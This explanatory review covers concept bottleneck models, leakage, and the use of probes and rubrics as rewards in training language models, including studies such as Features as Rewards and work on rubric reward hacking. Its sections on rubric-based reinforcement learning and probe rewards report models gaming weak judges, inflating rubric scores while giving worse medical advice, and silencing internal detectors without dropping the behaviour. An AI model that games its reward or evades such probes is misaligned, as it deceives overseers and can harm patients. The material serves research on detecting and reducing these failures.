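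But training can also push the concept loss too far. El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe overfitting, in which a network fits its training data so closely that it does worse on new data, as an instance of Goodhart's law. Labelers' mistakes also limit how much reducing the concept loss can help. Suppose labelers mislabel 40 of 1,000 scans, and a head disagrees with the labels on 100 scans, including those 40. Training the head to match every label raises the number of correct scores from 940 to 960. If a better head disagrees on only 50 scans, including the same 40, the same training lowers the number from 990 to 960.

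## What happens when a concept score is itself used as the reward?

The reward models in the previous section gave each answer one overall score. Engineers can instead base the reward on a named property, such as "this claim is false" or "this reply is toxic". They measure the property with a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal values, or activity, much like a concept head on a frozen network. Unlike the scores in a concept bottleneck model, a probe's score isn't used to produce the model's answer, so it affects the model only if engineers train the model on it.

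### Two ways to train on a probe's score

The simplest probe computes its score p from the activity h, a list of numbers, as

p = σ(w · h + b)

where w holds one weight for each number, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the result between 0 and 1. Engineers can add this score to the training loss and let the correction pass back through the probe. The slope of p with respect to h is p(1 − p)w, so the correction specifies how each internal number should change. Training can then lower the score by changing the activity directly, much as the task loss changes concept scores in joint training.

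Engineers can also use the score only as a reward. The model writes several answers, the probe scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring answers more likely. If the model gives answer y with probability π(y) and the reward for it is R(y), training raises

average reward = Σ π(y) × R(y)

by changing the probabilities. Suppose two equally likely answers have rewards of 0.8 and 0.2, which average 0.5. Making the better answer 90% likely raises the average to 0.74, although neither answer's own reward has changed. The activity changes too, because the same weights produce both the activity and the answers, but only indirectly.

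If the probe reads the model being trained, training could change the score of a given answer, even indirectly. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026), which trains a model to write practice tasks, avoids this by having the probe read a frozen copy of the original model, so the reward depends only on the text. The probe can still misjudge some texts, and training makes those texts more likely if they score well. Training against an internal detector has sometimes stopped the detector from firing without removing the behaviour, so researchers have to check the score and the behaviour separately.

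### Rewarding a model for correcting its false claims

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes to reduce hallucinations, or false claims presented as fact, in Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open Google model with 12 billion parameters. Gemma wrote four long answers to each of about 21,000 questions on subjects such as law, medicine and history. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model with web search, picked out the checkable claims and looked each one up twice. It rated 65% of the roughly 5 million claims as supported and 23% as unsupported. The rest were unclear or got different results from the two checks.

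The researchers trained four probes on the frozen Gemma's activity. One finds where each claim begins and ends, and another estimates the probability that the claim is false. To train the other two, they told Gemma which of its claims were unsupported and asked it to keep, correct or retract each one. Gemini graded the corrections and retractions, and the researchers trained one probe to predict the correction grades and the other to predict the retraction grades. Only 15% of the corrections fixed the error.

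During reinforcement learning, the first two probes flagged suspicious claims, and the model being trained made 32 attempts to deal with each. A copy of the original Gemma first checked whether an attempt was readable and specific. If it was, the reward came from the correction or retraction probe, which read the frozen Gemma's activity. Because retracting is easier than correcting, the researchers capped the reward at 0.65 for a retraction and 0.95 for a correction. They also added a penalty that grew whenever retractions exceeded 40% of the attempts. Even so, after 60 training steps the model correctly retracted about 50% of the false claims that the probes caught and fixed only 3%. After 360 steps, it correctly retracted 36% and fixed 17%.

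The untrained model made about 17.5 false claims per answer, out of 64 claims. The reductions below are relative to that number. The two figures marked "about" follow from the counts Prasad and colleagues published.

| Set-up | Reduction in false claims |
|---|---|
| Untrained model, with its corrections inserted as it writes | about 31% |
| Trained model writing without corrections | 10% |
| Trained model, with corrections recorded separately | 31% |
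| Trained model, with corrections inserted, one attempt each | about 57% |
| Trained model, with corrections inserted, best of 32 attempts | 58% |

Letting the probes choose the best of 32 attempts therefore added only about one percentage point. Of the 58%, 10 points came from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place, 13 from its corrections and retractions, and 35 from the effect of inserted corrections on later text. The trained model made almost as many claims as before, so it had not simply become less specific.

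Training directly on the graded corrections and retractions, without reinforcement learning, gave a reduction of only 39% in a single run. In an earlier version of the project, the researchers rewarded the model using Gemma's own written grades, and the model became more prone to hallucinate. The probes extracted information from Gemma's activity that was missing from its written judgments.

The reward also gave no credit for keeping a flagged claim, even when the claim was true. The first two probes wrongly flagged about one true claim per answer. The untrained model left roughly a third of these claims alone, while the trained model left almost none. The correction and retraction probes were trained only on responses to false claims, so their scores for fixing an error had no correct value when the claim was true.

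### Did the probes stay accurate?

The probes that detect false claims worked nearly as well on the trained model's activity as on the original's. They caught 62% of false claims before training and 61% after, while false alarms rose from 1.2 to 1.3 per answer. The two reward probes also remained useful. When they were used to choose the best of 32 corrections, the success rate was almost the same whether they read the trained model or the frozen original. Goodfire, the company behind the research, concludes in a companion article, *Features as Rewards*, that changing the model's behaviour was far easier than changing its representations. But *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* raises the worry that optimizing against any interpretability tool eventually degrades it.

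The result is weaker evidence against that worry than it first appears, because the model may not have changed much. The average KL divergence between the original and trained models was below 0.02 per token (a word or part of a word). *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) excluded four models trained by reinforcement learning because a model that has barely changed cannot test whether a probe survives change. In a preliminary run, these models' activity was almost identical to that of the original models, and a probe's AUC changed by at most 0.002.

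Gemini also graded the final results, using the same prompts and search tools that had produced the training labels. If Gemini wrongly accepts some kind of claim, the probes can learn that mistake and the evaluation will count it as a success. Prasad and colleagues checked more than 500 examples by hand, which makes frequent obvious mistakes less likely, but the experiment mainly tests whether the probes kept agreeing with Gemini.

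### Two training methods, one toxicity probe

In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (October 2025), Wehner and Fritz tried both ways of using a probe's score on a 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma. A text classifier labeled the model's replies to toxic comments as toxic or not. The researchers then trained several linear probes to predict these labels from the activity in one layer, and held two of them out of all further training as a check.

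For preference optimization, the original model wrote five replies to each of 10,000 comments. The probe's scores were used only to select the least and most toxic reply to each comment, and training made the model favour the less toxic one. For supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to predict the toxic comments themselves, with a penalty on the probe's score whose gradient passed through the probe into the model's activations. This second method tests whether a model can learn from toxic text without becoming more toxic.

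Before training, 22% to 23% of replies were toxic. The last three columns show the AUC of the probes used in training, the two held-out probes, and two new probes trained on the finished model.

| Training | Toxic replies | Original probes | Held-out probes | Retrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences chosen by the text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| Preferences chosen by one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
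| Preferences chosen by ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Fine-tuning without a probe penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Fine-tuning with one probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Fine-tuning with ten probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

Preference optimization reduced toxicity by more than a third, and the original probe remained accurate. When fine-tuning used a penalty from one probe, that probe's AUC was 0.03 lower than without the penalty, while retrained probes reached an AUC of 0.973. The model's activity still contained information about toxicity, but the original probe detected it slightly less well.

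Wehner and Fritz suggest that preference optimization preserves the features a probe uses because the model must distinguish good replies from bad ones. But the model is trained only on pairs of texts, whether a probe or the text classifier chose them. Any real difference in results between the probe and the classifier must come from which pairs each chose, and the suggestion doesn't explain why that choice would matter so much.

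The numbers are also noisy. Each condition had one training run, and the toxicity rates come from 100 prompts, so the penalty's apparent benefit in fine-tuning is a difference of only three replies. The AUCs for fine-tuning come from a penalty weight of 1. In a separate comparison, the researchers raised the weight as far as 1,000 and toxicity did not fall steadily, but they measured only toxicity. The study therefore provides little evidence about how strong pressure affects a probe.

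AUC can also stay the same when the scores change, because it depends only on their order. For example, it doesn't change if every score falls by half. Wehner and Fritz think that fine-tuning mostly lowered the scores without changing their order. If so, someone who kept the old cut-off would miss toxic replies until they lowered it.

### A more accurate probe can be a worse reward

Probes can also score several named criteria at once. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used rubrics, which are checklists of criteria for a good answer to a particular question. A linear probe on a frozen model estimated whether an answer met each criterion, and the weighted total was the reward. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, provided the labels and also scored the trained models. The untrained model scored 0.232 on science questions.

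| Size of the model the probe reads | Probe's agreement with GPT-4o (F1) | Score after training on the probe's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| 4 billion | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| 8 billion | 0.864 | 0.506 |

The most accurate probe produced the worst trained model. Xie and colleagues suggest that the larger probes gave too many answers nearly the same extreme score, so the rewards differed too little to guide reinforcement learning. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* gives the same warning, and measures how much a probe's reward varies across the model's own outputs before using the probe. Accuracy on a fixed set of examples is therefore a poor guide to how well a score works as a reward.

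Human judges also saw an improvement. In a blind comparison, members of the research team preferred the answers of the model trained with the 1.7-billion-parameter probe in 72 of 100 cases. GPT-4o's scores favoured that model in 80 of the same cases.

*When Internal Feedback Goodharts* reports a worse outcome from choosing a robot's actions by features inside its control network that were associated with success. The chosen actions had much higher feature scores than random ones, but the robot completed its task in only one of four trials, no better than with random choices. The unmodified controller succeeded in all four. Four trials are too few to estimate a success rate, but they show that a feature can be associated with success without being useful for choosing successful actions.

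### Named scores in reward models

When a reward model outputs several named scores, their meaning can shift before anyone trains a language model on them. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) combines scores for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity with a single score learned from people's choices between answers. Both parts share a network, and joint training gradually adjusts the named scores to favour the answers people preferred. The paper presents this as an advantage because the combined score then predicts preferences better. But if people preferred an answer for its accuracy, its "coherence" score may also rise, which would be a form of leakage.

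*Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) builds the reward model as a concept bottleneck and, by default, weights the concept and preference objectives equally. The preference objective acts as the task loss, so the causes of leakage in other jointly trained bottlenecks apply here too.

### What training does to a checklist

Rubrics provide the clearest measurements of named scores under optimization pressure. In most systems, a language model judges whether an answer meets each criterion, and a fixed weighted sum turns those judgments into a reward. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, using either a weak or a strong judge. Every 25 steps, three leading models from different companies judged the same answers against the same criteria.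 The researchers then counted how many of the criteria that the training judge had newly accepted were rejected by all three other models.

| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the three models before training, medicine | 83% | 92% |
| Agreement with the three models before training, science | 76% | 92% |
| Newly accepted criteria that all three reject, medicine | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
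| Newly accepted criteria that all three reject, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

On medical questions, the weak judge agreed with the three models on 83% of criteria overall, but the three models unanimously rejected at least 39% of the marks that training had just changed from "not met" to "met". As with the flawed X-rays, errors were much more common among the cases that optimization had selected. The share of rejected marks rose, which could partly mean that genuine improvements were running out. But the weak judge's reward kept climbing after the three models' scores had levelled off, so its marks were also tracking independent judgment less closely. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the score as a combination of true quality, bias and noise, in which training increases the bias.

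Both judges made the same kinds of mistake. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, treated implied points as stated, or accepted a related point in place of the required one. Training made these mistakes more frequent but didn't change their proportions. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tracks them during training by having a stronger judge from another model family regrade the answers every 20 steps. Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that takes less compute. It compares the probability the model assigns to the same answers with and without the rubric in its instructions. This measure peaked within 100 steps of when the three models' scores peaked.

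### When accurate marks add up to a worse answer

A strong judge did not fully solve the problem. On medical questions, the three leading models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric. Without it, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, relevant and concise. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded including something, and only about 9% rewarded being correct or leaving something out. The total score could therefore diverge from overall quality even if every criterion was marked correctly.

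*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) traces part of this failure to the sum. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics and tested it on other criteria written by physicians. Its score on the usual kind of rubric rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while its score on the physicians' criteria fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Another language model graded both. When a user wrote that their baby had a fever, the trained model's reply was more than 10,000 characters long and met neither of the physicians' criteria for the case.

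The researchers could see the incentive before training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and measuring how the reward changed. Naming a relevant medical item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. A harmless rewording changed the reward by about as much as that deletion.

Their remedy is to group related criteria and give credit only if an answer meets all of them, so that easy points can't make up for a missed decision within the group. Suppose a group has three equally weighted criteria that an answer meets independently, with a 90% chance of meeting the first and a 10% chance of meeting the second. Raising the chance of meeting the third by 10 percentage points adds 0.1 / 3, or about 3.3% of the group's weight, under a simple sum, but only 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.9%, under the grouped rule.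 *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses a similar condition to train one of its models, which gets credit for a short answer only if the answer is correct.

Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the loss on the physicians' criteria. The full method also rejects a group if the answer makes a serious mistake, such as delaying urgent care. It raised the score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's 54.1. It also raised the usual rubric score to 35.0. Cutting the answers' length by 42% made no difference. Increasing the penalty for moving away from the original model restored the score on the physicians' criteria only when the penalty was strong enough to stop the model from learning.

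The damage depended on the subject. Two judges that saw no rubric both preferred the untrained model in medicine but disagreed about science. In writing, they preferred the untrained model in less than 2% of comparisons. A sum of named scores may be a reasonable reward when an answer's strengths can make up for its weaknesses, but in medicine, good general advice doesn't make up for failing to send a patient to hospital.

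## Must a concept layer lose accuracy to keep its meanings?

The medical rubrics left out part of what makes an answer good, and a concept bottleneck model's list of concepts can also be incomplete. Suppose two patients have the same values for every named concept but need different treatments. If the concept layer passes on only those values, the label predictor must predict the same treatment for both patients, however long it trains. Engineers can accept the lower accuracy, extend the list, or let unnamed information through.

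### What an incomplete list costs

If c stands for the true values of the named concepts, the highest accuracy a label predictor can reach from c alone is

Σ P(c) × P(most common answer given c)

Suppose a task has 200 equally common bird species, every photograph of a species has the same concept labels, and the species have only 170 different combinations of labels among them. The label predictor can be right about only one species per combination, so its accuracy can't exceed 170 / 200, or 85%.

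When the list of concepts is complete, a strict concept layer may lose little accuracy. On the knee X-rays, Koh and colleagues found that an independently trained model had about the same error in the arthritis grade (0.435) as an ordinary network (0.441). The independently trained model misidentified 24.0% of the bird photographs, compared with 19.9% for the jointly trained model and 17.5% for the ordinary network.

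In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when most of the concepts are missing. Their strict model rounds every score to 0 or 1. They also trained a simple classifier on the true concept values.

| Task | Ordinary network | Strict concept model | Classifier given the true concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, 112 concepts | 68.6% | 69.6% | 100% |
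| Birds, 22 concepts | 64.8% | 47.9% | 84.9% |
| Other animals, 85 concepts | 92.9% | 92.3% | 100% |
| Other animals, 9 concepts | 92.5% | 68.2% | 76.2% |

With nine animal concepts, even the true concept values gave much lower accuracy than the ordinary network, so the short list was a serious limit. With 22 bird concepts, the true values gave higher accuracy than the ordinary network, so most of the strict model's loss came from errors in its concept scores. If 22 scores were each right 95% of the time, independently of one another, all 22 would be right on only about 32% of photographs. Such errors do more harm in a short list, because a longer list often has other concepts that can make up for a wrong score.

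A better concept head might therefore recover some of the lost accuracy without leakage, but perhaps not all of it, because the species-wide labels include features that a photograph doesn't show.

### Adding unnamed channels

A hybrid concept bottleneck model gives the label predictor some extra numbers z alongside the concept scores:

ŷ = f(ĉ, z)

The concept loss doesn't apply to z, so these unnamed channels can carry any information from the image that helps with the final answer. Some language models with concept layers, such as Steerling-8B, have unnamed channels too. Concept embedding models get extra capacity from the vectors they keep for each concept. With 22 bird concepts, the embedding model that Marcou and colleagues tested was as accurate as the ordinary network.

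Koh and colleagues warned in 2020 that such a channel makes it impossible to change one concept cleanly. If the channel also contains information about bone spurs, overwriting the "bone spur" score leaves that information in place.

Marcou and colleagues try to solve this by making the unnamed channels respond to corrections. Their network estimates how each channel varies together with each concept. For one concept and one channel, a correction changes the channel's expected value by

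(covariance of the two / variance of the concept's logit) × change in the concept's logit

When a user corrects the "long beak" score upwards, a channel that tends to rise with it also rises. This update only helps if the network has learned the right covariances, and the channels still have no names. This model identified 68.2% of the birds using 22 concepts and 20 unnamed channels.

### Taking the concepts from a trained network

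Engineers can also look for concepts that a network already uses. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) start with an ordinary network trained on the final task. They then train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds the first one's internal values from a set of units while keeping most of the units at zero. Ideally, each unit responds to one recognisable feature. On the bird photographs, fewer than 8 of 512 units were active at a time.

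GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, compares ten pictures that strongly activate a unit with ten that don't, and suggests a name for the unit. It then marks the named concept as present or absent in up to about 1,000 pictures. The researchers train a new concept head on these labels, freeze it, and train a linear label predictor on its scores. They don't use the original units as concept scores because each name is only a guess about what its unit responds to. Naming and labeling cost about $0.16 per concept, or roughly $420 for the 2,648 concepts used on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs in 1,000 classes.

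To limit leakage, De Santis and colleagues restrict how many concepts can contribute to an answer. They multiply each concept's logit by its weight, ignore the sign, and count how many of the largest contributions are needed to reach 95% of the total. In the results below, they allow five concepts on average.

| Task | Ordinary network | Mechanistic concept bottleneck | Best other concept model tested |
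|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 76.7% | 73.7% | 69.1% |
| Skin lesions | 79.4% | 72.8% | 64.6% |
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 72.2% | 62.2% |

Accuracy drops by only 3 to 7 percentage points, but a small drop doesn't show that the names are right. The researchers tested this by replacing the bird concepts with random words such as "pizza" and labeling the pictures again. VLG-CBM, an earlier method, matched the ordinary network's accuracy with only one or two random words per answer. It looks for each concept only in pictures of the species assigned to that concept, so even a meaningless word becomes a label for the species.

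The mechanistic model labels concepts without regard to species. When about three to five concepts contributed to each answer, the model was more accurate with the real names than with random words. With ten or more, random words did about as well, so accuracy at that level is weak evidence that the names fit. Even with three to five concepts, random words did much better than chance, so some leakage remained.

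The labels are also uncertain. GPT-4.1 agreed with the crowdworkers' labels on individual bird photographs 69% of the time when it labeled 25 at once, and 74% when it labeled them one at a time. The crowdworkers made mistakes too, so these figures don't give GPT-4.1's true error rate. The method reduces the problem of missing concepts, but it relies on one model both to name the concepts and to label them.

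### What interventions test

Researchers usually test a concept layer by replacing its scores with the labeled values, a few at a time, and checking whether the final answers improve. Koh and colleagues found that correcting two of the ten knee concepts reduced the error in the grade from more than 0.4 to about 0.3.

How well corrections work depends on what the label predictor saw in training. When Koh and colleagues corrected every concept, independent training did best because its label predictor had learned from the labeled values. Models that pass on logits are harder to correct, since no particular logit means "present", so they used the 95th percentile of the logits from the training data. When they trained a joint model to pass on probabilities instead, corrections worked better, but the error without corrections rose from 19.9% to 22.4%.

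Correcting a model's concept scores can reveal that its label predictor makes little use of them. Marcou and colleagues trained one version of their bird model with 500 unnamed channels and no training on corrected concepts. Its concept scores were about as accurate as those of their other versions, but correcting them barely changed its final accuracy.

Passing the test is weaker evidence, because it shows that the concepts affect the answer but other information may affect it too. Debot and Marra (2025) point out in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* that a model can respond well to corrections while still relying heavily on unnamed channels. Conversely, a model without leakage can respond slowly. According to *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), models with hard scores reach high accuracy once users have corrected most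 concepts, but improve much less after only a few corrections.

Koh and colleagues also ran the bird test under favorable conditions. They assumed that experts make no mistakes, and they used the species-wide labels as corrections, so each correction also gives information about the species.

### The case against leakage

The main argument for a strict concept layer is that its named scores account for the whole answer. If two knees have the same ten scores, they get the same grade. A radiologist who disagrees with the grade knows that either a score or the rule for combining them must be wrong, and can check both. With leakage, two knees that match on every named concept may get different grades for reasons the radiologist can't see. Correcting a score may also erase information that the radiologist didn't know was there, as in the biopsy example.

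A strict layer can also block misleading information. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of background, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network misidentified 62.7% of the birds, compared with 48.2% for independently trained concept models. The concepts helped because many species share each one, so each concept appeared against several types of background during training. An unnamed channel could pass information about the background directly to the label predictor.

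Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such shortcuts and changes in the data are legitimate concerns, but regards shortcuts as a general problem of neural networks. They are, though a strict concept layer offers some protection against them, and unnamed channels weaken that protection.

### The case for benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that concept lists are almost always incomplete in practice, because engineers can't foresee everything a task needs or afford to label it all. People are also unlikely to use a model that is much less accurate than the alternatives. A useful model therefore needs some way to pass on the missing information, so the aim should be to control leakage rather than eliminate it.

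The proposal divides the concept layer into the parts that a correction overwrites, c̄, and the remainder, R. Leakage is benign if it meets two conditions. The first, sufficiency, is

I(y; R | c) ≈ I(y; x | c)

The right-hand side is the information that the image x provides about the answer y beyond the true concepts c. Sufficiency requires the remainder to carry all of it. The second condition, localization, applies to each concept i:

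I(y; c̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(y; cᵢ | c₋ᵢ)

Here Rᵢ is the remainder that belongs to concept i, and the subscript −i means all the other concepts. The condition requires that the part a correction overwrites contain the concept's own contribution to the answer. If the remainder held a second copy of "striped", the label predictor could keep using that copy after a user corrected the score.

To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the usual loss:

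task loss + λ × concept loss + μ × task loss with every concept corrected

For the last term, training replaces all the concept scores with their labels and penalises the model if its answer is still wrong. When every concept is correct, the lowest possible cross-entropy loss is

H(y | c, R) = H(y | c) − I(y; R | c)

The data fixes H(y | c), so training can lower this loss further only by putting more of the missing information into R. This pushes training towards sufficiency.

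Nothing in the formula directly enforces localization. Espinosa Zarlenga suggests that it arises because reading a concept from the corrected score is simpler than storing another copy elsewhere. One experiment trained an ordinary network without a concept loss but overwrote 22 of its internal values with the concept labels when computing the new term. Those values came to predict the concepts with an average AUC of 80.8%. The network still learned from the labels through the overwriting, but no part of the loss compared its values with them.

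### Accuracy with 500 unnamed channels

The main example uses the 22-concept bird task. Espinosa Zarlenga compares an independently trained model, treated as free of leakage, with a hybrid model that has 500 unnamed channels and the new loss term.

| | Without leakage | With 500 unnamed channels |
|---|---|---|
| Species identified correctly | 47.61% | 73.31% |
| Average concept AUC | 93.90% | 93.65% |

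AUC is the chance that a photograph labeled with the concept gets a higher score than one without that label. The unnamed channels raised species accuracy by 25.7 percentage points and barely changed how well the concept scores matched their labels. The hybrid model also responded better to corrections.

Espinosa Zarlenga then checked which inputs mattered most to the label predictors. Both are linear, so each input has one weight per species, and the researcher compared the five inputs with the largest weights for each species in the two models. On average, the models shared 4.31 of these inputs, even though the hybrid model had 522 inputs in total. Two leak-free models that differed only in their random starting points shared 4.45. A hybrid model trained without the new term shared only 2.01 with the leak-free model.

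These results show that a model with leakage can still respond to corrections. They also show that the new loss term changes how the label predictor uses its concepts, since the named concepts regain most of the largest weights.

### What the user still cannot see

A list of the five largest weights gives little information about the other 517. Suppose five named concepts each add 1 to a species' score, and 500 unnamed channels each add 0.02. The named concepts fill the top five places but add only 5 in total, while the unnamed channels add 10. The size of a weight also depends on the scale of its input. If a channel's values become ten times larger and its weight ten times smaller, every answer stays the same, but the channel may drop out of the top five.

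Concept AUC can't settle the matter either, because it doesn't measure what the unnamed channels contain. The difference in species accuracy is more informative, because it implies that the hybrid model was right and the leak-free model wrong on at least 25.7% of the photographs. The two models' concept scores were almost equally accurate, so the unnamed channels probably account for most of these extra correct answers. A user who reads the 22 concept scores can't see what those channels contributed.

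Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that no model can fully explain its predictions with an incomplete list of concepts. But this overlooks the difference between explaining the correct answer and explaining the model's answer. A strict model may lack the concepts it needs to identify the right species, but its answer, right or wrong, follows entirely from its concept scores. The hybrid model's answer also depends on information that has no name.

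Debot and Marra measured how much the final answer relies on the unnamed channels. They replaced those channels with values that don't depend on the image and counted how often the answer stayed the same. When they trained models only for accuracy, many answers changed, even on a task of adding handwritten digits, where the named concepts contained everything the models needed.

They then added a penalty for answers that change without the unnamed channels. For a linear model predicting whether a face looks young, accuracy fell only from 84.94% to 84.75%, while the largest weights moved from unnamed channels to concepts such as grey hair. Keeping the concepts central to the answer can therefore reduce accuracy very little. On the digit task, however, linear models could be accurate or independent of their unnamed channels, but not both, because a weighted sum of the digit concepts can't do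 the addition. The models used the channels to store combinations of digits instead. More flexible label predictors were both accurate and independent of the channels, but their rules are harder for people to read.

The same comparison could help with individual decisions. A hospital could show the doctor the model's answer with and without the unnamed channels. If the two answers differed, the doctor would know that the named concepts don't account for the recommendation.

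### Correcting only some of the concepts

The new loss term trains the model for the case where every concept is correct, but a busy doctor may check only two or three. Suppose a concept head often misses striped chests when birds face away from the camera. An unnamed channel may detect which way the bird faces, and the label predictor may learn that "no stripes" together with "facing away" often means a sparrow. If a user corrects the score to "striped", the label predictor receives "striped" together with "facing away", a combination that was rare in training, and its answer may get worse.

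Verghese and colleagues tested partial corrections on the bird photographs, using 80 lists of 50 concepts. They corrected the concepts in 512 random orders and tracked the average task loss. With Espinosa Zarlenga's loss term, correcting all 50 concepts usually helped, but in 91.2% of the orders the loss rose above its starting level at least once.

They therefore added a penalty that applies whenever one more correction raises the task loss:

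max(0, loss after the correction − loss before it)

This reduced the share of harmful orders to 51.4% and lowered the largest average rise in loss from 0.0054 to 0.0004. Species accuracy stayed at about 78%. Most of the harm was therefore small on average, although the harm to a few photographs could be larger than the average.

Adding Espinosa Zarlenga's loss term also made the concept scores less accurate, raising their mean squared error against the labels from 0.141 to 0.156. The error fell to 0.146 with the second penalty. The researchers' penalty can't change the concept scores directly, because they block its corrections from reaching the scores.

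Verghese and colleagues prove that the two conditions can't guarantee helpful corrections. This is less of a contradiction than it may seem, because Espinosa Zarlenga, a co-author of the proof, had already written that the outcome depends on the label predictor as well as on the information in the concept layer. The proof still means that engineers can't call leakage benign just because a model meets both conditions. They also have to test the corrections users are likely to make.

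### Labeling mistakes remain

Both sides of this dispute measure concept scores against concept labels. In the bird task, each label applies to a whole species, so neither model's AUC measures whether its scores describe what is visible in a photograph.

A model can use unnamed channels to give the right answer even when its named score repeats a labeler's mistake. In the hospital example, labelers marked 40 patients with tumours as clear, so their labels don't fully determine who has cancer. By the definition of sufficiency, the unnamed channels should carry the missing information.

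The model can then output "no tumour" for those 40 patients and still predict cancer. Its concept scores all match their labels and its final answers are all right, but the tumour score is wrong for every patient the labelers misread. If a doctor notices one of these tumours and changes the score to "present", the label predictor receives a combination of scores that never occurred in training, so the correction might make its answer worse.

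A strict model trained on the same labels would also output "no tumour" for these patients, and it would probably miss their cancer. The hybrid model's answer at least visibly conflicts with its concept score. A hospital could use such conflicts to choose scans for a second look, as long as its doctors don't treat the concept score as the explanation for the answer.

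## Do concept layers in large language models keep their meanings at scale?

Steerling-8B is an 8-billion-parameter language model with both named and unnamed channels, like the hybrid image models. Guide Labs, which built it, argues that the named concepts in such models become clearer as the models grow. Most of the evidence comes from the company's own report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. In its release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), Guide Labs proposes adjusting concepts directly instead of using thousands of safety training examples, which can only work if the concepts mean what their names suggest.

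### How a prediction splits into concepts

At each position in a text, a language model computes a list of numbers, h, which its output layer turns into a logit for every possible token. Steerling-8B has a concept module just before the output layer, which rewrites h as a sum of three parts:

h = k + u + ε

The known part, k, comes from 33,732 named concepts. The module gives each concept a score between 0 and 1, multiplies the score by a vector learned for that concept, and adds up the results. The unknown part, u, works the same way but uses 101,196 unlabeled concepts. The residual, ε, is the rest of h.

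Because the output layer only multiplies and adds, every token's logit is the sum of contributions from the concepts and the residual. In a made-up example, a logit of 5 for "stock" consists of 2 from the concept "Investing and Capital Markets", 2 from other concepts and 1 from the residual.

The split is exact only because the residual makes up any difference, so it would be exact even if every concept had the wrong name. Replacing the vector for "Investing and Capital Markets" with a random one that contributed −3 would raise the residual's contribution from 1 to 6 and leave the total at 5.

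Leakage can also make a name incomplete. In Guide Labs' example, a "sports" score carries information about gender as well. The split shows the score's effect correctly, but the name only partly explains that effect.

### What the training losses allow

Guide Labs trains the whole model jointly on four equally weighted losses. The language-modelling loss, which is the task loss, penalises wrong predictions of hidden tokens. The concept loss penalises concept scores that differ from the labels. A reconstruction loss trains the unknown part to match what is left of h after subtracting the correctly labelled concepts, and an independence loss penalises information in the unknown part that is already in the known part.

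The labels show which concepts appear in a passage of roughly 150 tokens, or 256 for mathematics and code, but not where. The concept loss therefore combines the scores of all n tokens in the passage:

passage score = 1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂) … (1 − kₙ)

This makes leakage possible. If a passage has the label "risk" and one token has a "risk" score of 0.99, the concept loss for "risk" is at most 0.01, whatever the other tokens' scores are. Joint training could use those other scores to store information that helps predict the text.

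Guide Labs limits this by sometimes replacing the predicted scores with the labels before they reach the output layer. When the labels are used, changing a predicted score can't improve the model's prediction. The replacement rate falls from 100% to 50% during the main training run, then to zero during mid-training, a shorter second stage.

The unlabeled concepts may also help, by carrying information that would otherwise end up in the labeled ones. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) describes the same remedy in earlier concept bottleneck models.

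### Where the labels come from

No one could label more than a trillion tokens by hand, so Guide Labs built an automated pipeline called Atlas. It used Mistral-Small-3.1, a 24-billion-parameter language model, to generate about 500 million short tags for 44 million passages, such as "machine learning" or "car failure". Atlas grouped the 14 million distinct tags into 80,000 clusters and discarded about 17,000 that Mistral rated as incoherent. Mistral then named the remaining clusters, and Atlas merged near-duplicates. This process produced about 33,600 of the final concepts, and the rest came from fixed lists for tone, demographic references and alignment.

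Guide Labs then trained a smaller network, the annotator, to predict the concepts in a passage. The annotator, built on a text-embedding model with 0.6 billion parameters, labeled the approximately 11 billion passages in the training data. Steerling-8B's concept head is therefore trained to reproduce these labels, which imitate Mistral's tags. In terms of the SmartVault problem, the concept loss favours a simulator of the annotator.

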